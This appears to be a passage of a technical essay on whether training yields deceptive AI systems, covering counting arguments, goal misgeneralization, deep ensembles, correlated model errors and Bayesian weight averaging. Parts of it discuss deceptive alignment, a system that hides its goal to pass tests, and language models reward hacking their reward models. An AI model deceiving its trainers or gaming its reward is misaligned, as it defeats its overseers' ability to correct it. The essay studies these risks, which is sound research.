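Many long-term goals could motivate deception, so one can argue that more of the possible systems that earn high reward are deceptive than aligned, and that training will therefore probably produce a deceptive one. Carlsmith's report calls this the counting argument. Carlsmith gives more credence to a looser version, which holds that there seem to be many ways to end up with a deceptive system, so the possibility deserves serious weight.

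Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, try to refute both versions with a parody. A network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^99,999,008 different functions get all the examples right. Practically none of these functions solves even half of the other problems. The counting argument therefore implies that the trained network should fail on new problems, but in practice networks learn to add. Belrose and Pope also cite an experiment showing that networks that fail in this way exist. Researchers deliberately searched for bad weight settings and found many that got nearly every training example right but scored below 53 percent on new ones, where guessing would give 50. Ordinary training found a setting that scored 98.5 percent.

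In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger replies that the parody counts functions when it should count programs. Infinitely many functions pass through a set of points on a straight line, and only one of them is the line. But many programs compute the line, because one can take the shortest and add any text that has no effect. A program that memorizes each point needs most of its length to store the points, which leaves less room for such text, so more programs of a given length compute the line than memorize the points.

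Another participant gave a version with a fixed amount of memory. Suppose a network works like a one-megabyte file, which has 8 million bits. A table of the training examples takes up half of the file, and the other 4 million bits can be anything, so 2^4,000,000 files contain the table. If a general rule takes ten kilobytes, it leaves 7.92 million bits free, so 2^7,920,000 files contain the rule. A random file that fits the examples is then overwhelmingly likely to contain the rule rather than the table.

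The memory example helps answer the most direct objection to using Solomonoff's theory here. Belrose and Pope object that results about Solomonoff induction are irrelevant because gradient descent never searches over programs of different lengths. It adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed. Hubinger replies that the analysis is easy to restate for algorithms of a fixed size, and that he used program length only because it is simple to reason about. Every file in the example has the same size, and the shorter rule still gets more weight, so a fixed size alone does not defeat the argument.

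The restated argument still depends on showing which computations leave parameters free in a real network. A file with unused bits at the end is a simplification, because the number of weight settings that implement a given computation depends on the architecture. An algorithm that is short in a programming language may be hard to implement in a network with a fixed number of layers. Hubinger says he would be happy to count over the actual parameters, but that researchers don't yet understand them well enough. The MNIST experiments estimated such probabilities for lists of labels, but did not measure the share of weight settings that would implement a deceptive planner.

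Belrose and Pope think that what is known about networks is evidence against deception. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, while a deceptive system must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. Deep networks also behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. Belrose and Pope put the probability that such deception arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their parody, if it works, removes a reason to expect deception, but it can't justify an estimate that low. The justification has to come from the evidence about what networks learn easily, which the essay covers in a few lines.

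A reader of the essay asked what counting contributes once we weight everything by simplicity. After 1,000 flips of a biased coin with 600 heads, nearly every possible guess about the bias is wrong, yet an estimate near 60 percent will be close to the truth. The reader also noted that training on a few altered levels led the CoinRun agent to go for the coin. Countless strange goals fit those levels too, so training seems to have favoured the intended goal over them. One reply was that the altered levels worked because they ruled out "go right", whereas a system that deceives its trainers would pass every such test whatever its goal was. The CoinRun agent couldn't plan a deception, so we can't tell from its behaviour which goal training would favour in a system that can.

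### When "simpler" just means "more probable"

Carlsmith warns against confusing the simplicity of a hypothesis with the simplicity of the cases it covers, a confusion that makes the second premise look safer than it is. Suppose a town has a thousand people, each equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" because it covers more suspects. People are inclined to call the first hypothesis simpler, though no individual suspect is simpler than another. Carlsmith calls this kind of simplicity "trivial simplicity". Similarly, "training will produce a deceptive system" could be probable because the class of deceptive systems is large, even if each one runs a more complicated algorithm than an aligned system.

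Goal B is an example. It is four times as probable as A, although every program for it is longer. Calling B "the simpler goal" for that reason would only restate that it is more probable.

The premise is informative only if we have a measure of simplicity that doesn't already depend on the probabilities, and evidence that training favours what is simple by that measure. Carlsmith distinguishes two candidate measures: the length of the code needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, and the number of parameters the network uses for it. He prefers the second because parameters are a resource that training actually has to allocate. Experiments such as those of Mingard and colleagues use independent measures and find that simple functions have higher prior probability. This gives the premise some support, but the experiments measure the simplicity of a network's outputs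 rather than of a goal inside it.

The Occam bound can encourage the same confusion, because its name suggests that short hypotheses are safer to trust. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* shows that the bound does not depend on the programs being short. It numbers all possible rules and picks out a small set with gigantic numbers, one for each prime up to the number of examples. Most of these rules need enormous programs. With 200 examples, the set has 46 members. A rule that is wrong at least 5 percent of the time gets 200 independent examples right with probability at most 0.95^200, so the chance that at least one such rule in the set does so is at most 46 times that, or about 0.16 percent. The guarantee is good because the set is small and was fixed before anyone saw the data, so 46 short programs chosen in advance would have the same guarantee.

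Counting requires a similar choice about what to list. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint along a random radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint anywhere in the disc. Each method assumes a uniform distribution, but over a different quantity. The post compares these methods to counting over goals, world models or some other simplified picture of a future system, which can each give different proportions.

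A critic replied there that friendly goals take up a tiny part of almost any space one might choose, unless one builds specific information into it. The post's author answered with a biological example. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. A trait's frequency among all possibilities is therefore weak evidence about what a process that selects for it will produce. The author still accepts that counting gives some evidence, but less of it the further the space is from how people train these systems. That seems right, and it means the question has to be answered mostly by studying training itself.

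A trained network also may not have a goal that one could swap out. In the toy model, the utility function is a separate component, and the search procedure optimizes for whichever function is put there. Belrose and Pope think that trained networks are more likely to contain many situation-dependent habits, and that people attribute a goal afterwards to summarize the behaviour. Even an explicit objective may not describe what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would probably select odd ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. Carlsmith adds that deceptive reasoning might need its own parameters. In either case, the search procedures would not be identical, so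 the difference in program length would depend on more than the difference between the two utility functions.

### Counting the goals that agents learn

Researchers can check how often training produces each goal by training many small agents. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of the maze in which Langosco and colleagues' agent had chosen the yellow gem over the red line. They shrank the maze to five squares by five, removed the dead ends and used pure colours, which cut a training run from about 40 hours of GPU time to 40 minutes. Within each experiment, they changed only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels.

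The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each agent on 1,000 new levels with two objects and recorded which object the agent reached first. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. These results are hard to describe as a preference for colour over shape.

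Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace it to the way the network receives images, as separate grids for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line appears in both grids, and an agent can learn to find it through either. An agent that relies on the red grid sees a yellow gem clearly but not a green line. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference. These choices accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how the agents chose between a yellow gem and a red line. There were exceptions, including one agent that preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

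The example is awkward for the argument about simple goals because "go to what shows up in the red grid" and "go to what shows up in the green grid" have descriptions of practically the same length. Ranking them by length doesn't separate them, and training didn't consistently produce the same one. A researcher who started with "colour" and "shape" as the candidates would have ranked the wrong hypotheses. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* uses a similar choice between colour and shape in an image classifier as a case where training always finds the same answer. The maze agents looked almost as consistent until the researchers changed the colour of the line.

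Like the BERT results, the even split is evidence against a strict MAP search but doesn't distinguish posterior sampling from path dependence. The runs here differed in their training levels as well as their starting weights.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for rare outcomes. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Exactly one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in a single pure colour. It isn't surprising to find some oddities among so many agents and tests, and none of them mattered in a maze. But an argument about the most probable goal doesn't cover an outcome that occurs once in 512 runs. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 2 percent chance of producing the outcome, and a 95 percent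 chance would require about 1,500 runs.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also warn that an explanation of why one trained model behaves as it does may no longer hold after developers retrain the model with a different seed.

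## Ensembles of separately trained networks

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several neural networks trained separately on the same task. If different seeds can produce networks that follow different rules, the ensemble can average over several hypotheses. It is the simplest practical substitute for Solomonoff's mixture, though it usually contains only five or ten networks.

### Training and averaging

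Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, start M networks from different random weights and train each one on the whole dataset, shuffled differently. They then average the outputs:

p(y | x) = (1/M) · Σ p_m(y | x)

Here p_m(y | x) is the probability that network m gives to label y for input x. "Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" recommends five networks. On ImageNet photographs, the error rate was 22.2 percent with one network, 19.1 percent with five and 18.7 percent with ten, so most of the gain came from the first five.

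Disagreement between the members measures uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add up the relative entropies between each member's probabilities and the average, a sum that is zero when all members make the same prediction. They also trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters, for which no digit is the right answer. As they added members, the averaged predictions for letters became much less confident. But disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the members make, and they agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

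A forecast's error can be measured as its squared distance from the outcome, counting 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) show in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that the ensemble's error equals the average error of its members minus the variance of their predictions. For example, if there are two possible labels and two networks give the correct one probabilities of 90 and 50 percent, their errors are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The averaged forecast of 70 percent has an error of 0.18, and the difference of 0.08 is the variance. Averaging is therefore never worse, in expectation, than picking a member at random, but it gains nothing when the members make identical predictions.

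### Equal weights that stay equal

Solomonoff's mixture weights each hypothesis by its posterior probability, while the ensemble gives each of its M members a weight of 1/M. The posterior can affect the ensemble only through how often training finds each function. If training behaves like posterior sampling, a function with 40 percent of the posterior will supply two of the five members on average, and equal weights are appropriate. If the optimiser or the batch size makes training find some functions more often than their posterior probability implies, the ensemble will give those functions too much weight.

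The weights also usually stay the same after deployment. Updating them as Solomonoff's mixture does would take little computation whenever the correct answer becomes known. Suppose five members start with equal weights, and one assigns the correct answer a probability of 90 percent while the others each assign it 10 percent. That member's weight rises from 20 to 69 percent, and to 95 percent after a second such case.

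An ensemble that keeps its weights equal loses much of the mixture's guarantee. The average of five forecasts gives each outcome at least a fifth of the probability that any one member gives it. If the weights are updated, that factor of five applies once to the whole sequence, so the total log loss exceeds the best member's by at most ln 5, or about 1.6. With equal weights throughout, the factor can apply at every prediction, and the extra loss over a thousand predictions can reach 1,609.

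An ensemble with fixed weights can do better than Bayesian averaging when realizability fails. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that Bayesian averaging assumes one hypothesis is true and gradually selects it, whereas an ensemble combines its members into a predictor that may be better than any of them. For example, suppose a coin is fair and the only two hypotheses give heads a probability of 40 and 60 percent. An equal average always gives the correct probability of 50 percent, but the Bayesian posterior drifts at random and most of the time puts almost all its weight on one of the two wrong hypotheses.

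### How many members it takes to include a rare hypothesis

The mixture keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data, however small its weight, but an ensemble contains only what its training runs happened to find. If each member is an independent draw from the posterior, a hypothesis with posterior weight p appears at least once among M members with probability

1 − (1 − p)^M

For p = 1 percent and M = 5, this is 4.9 percent. A 95 percent chance of including the hypothesis takes 299 members.

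| Posterior weight of the hypothesis | Chance that five members include it | Members needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 41.0% | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

An ensemble works well when the posterior is split fairly evenly. For example, some maze agents found a yellow line through the red channel of the image and others through the green channel. If each agent were equally likely to be either kind, independently of the others, an ensemble of five would include both kinds 94 percent of the time, and a test with a green line would make the two kinds disagree.

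A five-member ensemble gives a hypothesis with 1 percent of the posterior either no weight or at least 20 percent. The hypothesis's expected weight over many ensembles is still 1 percent, but developers release only one of them. If the true hypothesis is missing from that ensemble, later observations can't add it. The mixture would give it a weight of 1 percent, so the mixture's expected total squared error from then on would be at most ln 100, or about 4.6.

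The machine that prints 1 forever is an example. When 512 of its 1,024 rules remain, five different rules drawn at random have only about a 1 percent chance of including the true one. If they don't include it, the first of the five switches to 0s at around step 597 on average, and the last at around step 939. Between those steps the rules disagree, which is a useful warning. After the last switch, all five wrongly predict 0 at every step with complete confidence.

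A missing hypothesis does less harm if another member makes nearly the same predictions, as when two coins have almost the same bias. But the calculation assumes independent posterior samples, which is optimistic. Abe and colleagues conclude from their experiments that ensemble members should not be treated as true samples from the posterior.

### What disagreement between members measures

Separate training produces different functions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested them on pictures of house numbers. On a scale where zero means identical predictions, the difference was 0.384 between networks from different random starts and 0.153 between networks saved at different points of the same training run.

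Fort and colleagues found that their separately trained networks still disagreed less often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. They derived this limit on disagreement for each level of accuracy. For example, two networks that are each 90 percent accurate on a task with ten labels should give different answers to about 19 percent of the images if their mistakes are independent.

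Abe and colleagues asked whether disagreement among networks provides information beyond a single network's own uncertainty. Their ensembles disagreed more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but the individual networks were also less certain about the unfamiliar images. Among images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the members disagreed almost as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers used exact Bayesian inference instead, the predictions still varied more on unfamiliar inputs.

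They also found that a larger single network can do as well as an ensemble. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one wider network had practically the same squared error, 0.084 on ordinary test images and 0.210 on a newly collected set. The two approaches helped on mostly the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones. More generally, an ensemble's accuracy on altered images was what one would expect from a single network with the same accuracy on ordinary images.

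This is good evidence against treating an ensemble as protection from changed conditions. It doesn't show that the larger network contains the same hypotheses as the ensemble, because these tests measure average performance over thousands of images. A hypothesis that differs from the others only in rare situations would hardly affect the average.

### Ensembles of language models

For language models trained on limited data, an ensemble can do better than one large network. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, repeating the text several times and carefully tuning the penalty on large weights. They fitted a curve to the losses of single models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and the curve levelled off at 3.43. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than that limit.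 As they added more models of this size, the ensemble's loss approached 3.34. A loss 0.09 lower means that the ensemble gives the correct next token about 9 percent more probability on a typical prediction.

They suggest an explanation from earlier theoretical work. When any one of several features is enough to classify an example, a single network tends to learn only one of them, and separately trained networks tend to learn different ones. The maze agents fit this pattern. The result for language models doesn't contradict Abe and colleagues, who had compared an ensemble with a single network that performed equally well. In the language-model experiment, the data were so scarce that, if the fitted curve is right, no single network trained by this method could match the ensemble.

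The averaging rule in these experiments also differed from the mixture's. Kim, Kotha and colleagues averaged the logits, which amounts to taking a geometric mean of the members' probabilities and rescaling it. Suppose four members give an event a probability of 0.1 percent and the fifth gives it 90 percent. The ordinary average is 18 percent, and the rescaled geometric mean is 0.6 percent. When logits are averaged, members that are confidently wrong can therefore almost cancel the one that is right. The mixture prevents this by summing probabilities.

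Running eight networks takes eight times as much compute as running one. Developers can avoid this by distilling the ensemble, which means training one new network, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's output. Kim, Kotha and colleagues had the ensemble generate text and trained the student on a blend of that text and the original data.

| Predictor trained on 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
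| One network with 300 million parameters | 3.57 |
| Eight such networks, averaged | 3.32 |
| One student distilled from the eight | 3.36 |
| One student distilled from a single network | 3.43 |

The student kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage. A student distilled from a single network of the same size also improved considerably, so averaging does not explain all of the gain. One theory treats this second case as a hidden ensemble of two networks, the teacher and the new student. The improvement depended on the blend of data, since a student trained only on the single teacher's text did worse than its teacher.

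Distillation preserves the ensemble's average prediction but not the disagreement among its members. The student network learns to give an event 50 percent whether every member gives it 50 percent or half give it 0 and half give it 100. The student also learns to copy the ensemble only on the kind of text it saw in training. On other inputs, its behaviour may depend on its own random seed, as with any single network.

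The student in these experiments did better when each passage came from one member than when it came from the average of all eight. The ideal predictor for passages from a single member would be a true mixture, which uses the beginning of a passage to infer which member probably generated it. The loss alone doesn't show whether the student learned to do this.

### Models that make the same mistakes

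Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. Among 349 models on another, the average was 42 percent, where random choice would give 13 percent.

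Some overlap beyond random choice is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to any reader. But the overlap was larger for pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture, and more accurate models had more similar errors even after the researchers allowed for these factors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure, and warns about using one language model to check another.

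Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated employers that each used a language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random and independent, only 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the agreement may not all be error. Still, the 20 models provided far fewer than 20 independent judgments.

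*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 problems, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study answered incorrectly. On one problem all 37 gave the same answer, and on six others 36 did. The answer key may be wrong for a few of these, but either way an ensemble of the 37 models would be almost unanimous on all seven.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so the vote missed an available correct answer on 14.1 percent of the questions. Updating the models' weights after each question would help, as long as someone reveals the answers. The total log loss would then exceed the best model's by at most ln 15, or about 2.7. Reweighting could not help on questions where every model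 is wrong.

### Members that share a pre-trained base

Pre-training is expensive, so developers who want an ensemble of language models often fine-tune several copies of one pre-trained model, which can still improve results. Kim, Kotha and colleagues continued training copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. One copy averaged 35.8 percent on three mathematics benchmarks, four copies together averaged 40.4 percent, and eight averaged 40.6 percent.

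Another of their results suggests that such copies stay close to each other. When the copies shared the Llama base, averaging their weights into one network worked slightly better than an ensemble. Averaging the weights of networks trained from scratch produced almost random answers. They suggest that weight averaging works only when the networks lie in the same basin of the loss, and that networks trained from different random starts do not.

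The BERT models described earlier also shared a base. They disagreed about sentences with subject and object swapped, so an ensemble of them would have signalled a problem there. Almost all of them failed on passive sentences, so the ensemble would have been wrong with high confidence.

A shared base also changes the coverage calculation. Suppose 2 percent of pre-trained models pass some tendency on to half of their fine-tuned copies, and the rest never pass it on. A single fine-tuned network then has a 1 percent chance of having the tendency, as in the table above. But the chance that at least one of five copies of the same base has it is only 1.9 percent, and with 299 copies it is 2 percent. Adding more copies would not raise it further, but more pre-training runs would.

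### Reward models under pressure

Correlated errors do the most damage when an optimization process exploits them. A reward model is a network that learns from human judgments to score a language model's answers. Developers then train the language model to get high scores. Reward hacking occurs when the language model learns to give answers that score well for the wrong reasons. An ensemble of reward models should help, because when one model scores an answer too highly, the others may not.

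Suppose the language model can try 10,000 bad answers, and each of five reward models overrates 1 percent of them. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one answer is overrated by all five is about one in a million. If the reward models also share a flaw that makes them overrate one answer in a thousand, all five overrate the same ten or so answers. If training finds just one of these, the language model learns to repeat it because it scores well. A shared flaw can therefore determine the final result even if it barely affects the average over random answers.

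*Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared ensembles of reward models that differ only in fine-tuning with ensembles of reward models that also come from separate pre-training runs. It found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, and described several hacks they did not prevent. Earlier work by Coste and others reached more optimistic conclusions, but used synthetic preference labels instead of human ones. *Helping or Herding?* also notes that methods that optimize against the worst plausible reward usually allow for having too few human comparisons, but not for what all the reward models failed to learn in pre-training.

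### Making the members differ

One objection to ensembles is that networks from one training process behave too much alike. Developers can make the members differ on purpose, and the results depend on how they do it.

One old method is to train each member on a different random sample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their ensembles worse, since such a sample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples. Abe and colleagues combined networks with different architectures but similar accuracy. These ensembles were no more robust to altered images than single networks with the same accuracy on unaltered images.

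Kim, Kotha and colleagues had more success by letting each member overfit. They doubled the number of passes through the data and halved the penalty on large weights. Each network's own loss rose from 3.57 to 3.71, but the loss that the ensemble approaches as it grows fell from 3.34 to 3.27. But training ten networks jointly to make their combined prediction accurate gave a loss only 0.02 below that of a single network. Independence between the runs seems to matter more than the number of networks.

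A more direct method is to add a loss term that rewards members for giving different answers. Both Lakshminarayanan and colleagues and Fort and colleagues suggested reducing the correlation between members in this way. Every member should give the correct label on the training examples, so the term is most useful on unlabelled inputs. In CoinRun, for instance, developers could show two agents levels with the coin in unusual places and reward them for moving differently, while still training both on the ordinary levels. One agent might then learn to get the coin and the other to go right, and a person could choose between them.

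Rewarding the members of an ensemble for disagreeing could find a hypothesis that 299 ordinary runs would miss. But the developers first have to supply inputs on which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. If they can do that for CoinRun, they can also add a few such levels to the ordinary training, which was enough to make the agent go for the coin far more often. The members can also disagree in many useless ways, such as by jumping on the spot. A network that hides its goal could still pass the test. Once developers have rewarded disagreement, the share of members that follow a rule no longer indicates how probable that rule is.

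### Averaging actions

An ensemble's predictions are easy to average because all its members assign probabilities to the same outcomes, but actions are harder to average. If one network steers a vehicle 30 degrees to the left of an obstacle and another steers 30 degrees to the right, averaging the two angles sends the vehicle straight into it.

Averaging the action probabilities avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor, ten steps from each end. One network always moves it left, toward a goal at that end, and the other always moves it right, toward a goal at the other end. If the agent picks between the networks with equal probability at every step, it needs 100 steps on average to reach either end, whereas each network alone would reach its goal in ten.

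Voting can also fail. Suppose one network prefers outcome A to B to C, a second prefers B to C to A, and a third prefers C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A system that follows the majority whenever it can swap one outcome for another will swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, and then repeat the cycle.

Averaging the networks' estimates of how good each outcome is would produce a consistent ranking only if the estimates are on a common scale. Multiplying all of one network's estimates by 1,000 would leave its own choices unchanged, but its estimates would then determine almost all of the group's choices. Probabilities don't have this problem because they always add up to 1.

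Developers could instead let one randomly chosen member control each whole episode. The system would then behave as coherently as that member, but it would again be acting on a single hypothesis within the episode. They could also let the system act only when all members agree, but then the agent in the corridor would never move.

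## Bayesian averaging over network weights

An ensemble contains only the networks that a few training runs found. Bayesian deep learning aims to average over every setting of the weights an architecture allows, counting each setting according to its prior probability and its fit to the data. For neural networks, this average is the closest counterpart to Solomonoff's mixture.

### The weight posterior

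Let θ (theta) be one complete setting of a network's weights and D the training data. The weight posterior is

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) · p(θ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior p(θ) is usually a bell curve centred on zero for each weight, and p(D | θ) is the probability that the network with these weights gives to the training labels. For a new input x, the averaged probability of label y is

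p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | D) dθ

The integral replaces the mixture's sum because weights vary continuously.

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) describes ordinary training as a crude approximation to this integral, in which one setting of the weights gets all the posterior probability. This approximation does little harm if the probable settings all make nearly the same predictions. Wilson and Izmailov expect averaging to help most when the data leave the weights underspecified, as they usually do for large networks.

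### How the approximations work

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a large network. As *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains, the main alternatives are to draw samples from the posterior or to fit a simpler distribution to it by optimization.

**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC)** draws samples from the posterior by simulating a particle sliding over a landscape that is low where the posterior is high. The particle's position is a setting of the weights. In each round, the algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the new position with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulation. After enough rounds, the particle has visited each region about in proportion to its posterior probability. Every small step uses the whole training set, which makes HMC extremely slow. It is exact only in the limit of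 infinitely many rounds, and no test can rule out that the particle has missed a large region.

**Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD)** needs much less computation. It resembles ordinary training with random noise added to each step, so the weights keep moving instead of settling in one place. Estimating the gradient from a small batch of examples introduces errors, as does the finite step size, and SGLD normally skips the accept-or-reject step that would correct them.

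**The Laplace approximation** fits a bell curve around the weights of an ordinarily trained network, wide in the directions where the posterior falls slowly and narrow where it falls fast. The full fit uses a table of curvatures with one entry for every pair of weights. A network with a million weights would need a trillion entries, so researchers simplify the table. The method leaves out every solution far from the trained network. In the maze experiments, for example, a bell curve around an agent that relies on the red grid could miss the agents that rely on the green grid.

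**Variational inference** chooses a family of simple distributions and searches for the member q that maximizes

(average of ln p(D | θ) under q) − (relative entropy between q and the prior)

The first term rewards settings that fit the data, and the second penalizes q for moving away from the prior. Maximizing the difference also brings q as close as possible to the posterior in relative entropy. In the common mean-field version, q treats all weights as independent, so it can't represent two weights that must change together. The search also tends to settle on one group of solutions, because this measure penalizes q more for covering improbable settings than for missing probable ones.

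### Near-exact sampling

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC on modern networks with almost no regard for the amount of computation required. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they used a 20-layer network and 512 specialised chips. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step used all 40,960 training images. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept 720 in total. This took the equivalent of more than 60 million passes through the data, whereas ordinary training needs at most a few hundred or thousand.

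They then compared HMC with methods that need less computation. In the table, agreement is the share of images on which a method's top label matches HMC's. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two. The corrupted images were altered with noise, blur and similar effects.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
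| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| One network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

Averaging clearly helped on ordinary images. Some sampled networks were very overconfident, but the average over samples was still well calibrated. For certain images, the chain moved back and forth between networks that gave the true label a probability near 1 and networks that gave it a probability near 0.

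On corrupted images, the near-exact HMC average did no better than a single network and much worse than the cruder averages. This surprised Izmailov and colleagues, because researchers often recommend Bayesian methods for data that differ from the training data. One possible explanation is that clean images leave some weights undetermined, so these weights keep random values from the prior, which affect the output once a picture contains noise. HMC was still slightly better than the ensemble at recognizing that pictures of house numbers were unfamiliar, so an average can be good at detecting unfamiliar images even if it classifies corrupted ones poorly.

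The samples may also be less exact than the first checks suggested. For 91 percent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, the chains passed a standard test of whether they had explored the same range. But *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the samples and found that the chains' accuracy differed by up to 8 percent on some corruptions, and that one chain was less robust than the other two on every corruption tested. The chains had apparently explored different parts of the posterior, and the difference was largely invisible on ordinary test images.

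### Posteriors that predict better when sharpened

A year before the HMC experiments, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues reported in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) that the correct posterior predicted worse than a single trained network. They got better predictions by raising the posterior to the power 1/T, with a "temperature" T below 1, and rescaling it. This sharpening favours the settings that were already most probable. It counts each training example 1/T times and also raises the prior to the power 1/T.

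The three rules for the machine that printed 1, 1, 1 had posterior weights of 40, 30 and 30 percent. At T = 1/10, these become about 90, 5 and 5 percent, and the predicted probability of a 0 falls from 60 to 10 percent. As T approaches zero, only the MAP estimate is left. If sharpening the posterior by lowering T always helped, the case for keeping all the hypotheses would be much weaker.

On CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues found a clear improvement at temperatures below 1/10 that persisted down to 1/10,000. For a network that classified film reviews, the best temperatures were roughly between 0.01 and 0.2. They also found that many earlier papers on Bayesian networks had used sharpened posteriors, in one case because of a programming mistake. Even at T = 1/10,000, however, the average of many networks was more accurate than one network from ordinary training.

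Wenzel and colleagues checked whether poor sampling was the cause. On artificial data they generated from the prior, their sampler agreed closely with HMC, and the unsharpened posterior predicted best. In theory, the unsharpened posterior should predict best when the assumptions behind it are true, so the results suggested that some assumption was wrong for real data.

Izmailov and colleagues reported that the effect mostly came from data augmentation, which means training on shifted or flipped copies of each picture. When they turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the effect disappeared. Augmentation makes the data more informative than the number of original pictures suggests, so some sharpening may be a reasonable correction. With HMC on the film reviews, T = 1 gave better accuracy than any other temperature they tried. On corrupted images, however, sharpening still helped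 considerably.

Data augmentation is only one cause of the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced it with augmentation alone, with an unsuitable prior alone, and with curation alone. Curation here means keeping only examples with clear labels when building the dataset, which makes each label more reliable than the model assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) noted that curation explains only part of the effect and that researchers still struggled to say exactly when it occurs.

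A more general explanation appears in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis that includes joint work by Zhang, Wu, Ortega and Masegosa. They prove that sharpening helps only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning it fits the data less closely than it should. A wrong prior or a wrong model of the labels can cause underfitting, but doesn't always. On this account, the 2020 result reflects a mismatch between the assumptions and the data, and is not a general argument against averaging.

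### Whether an ensemble counts as Bayesian

HMC takes far too much computation for everyday use, so it matters whether a deep ensemble already provides a Bayesian average. Wilson and Izmailov argue that it does so approximately. Separate training runs find different good solutions, and adding a solution unlike the others improves an estimate of the integral more than adding another sample from the same neighbourhood. They don't require the ensemble's members to be true samples from the posterior. The HMC comparison gives this view some support, because the ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than were those of mean-field variational inference, which is widely accepted as Bayesian.

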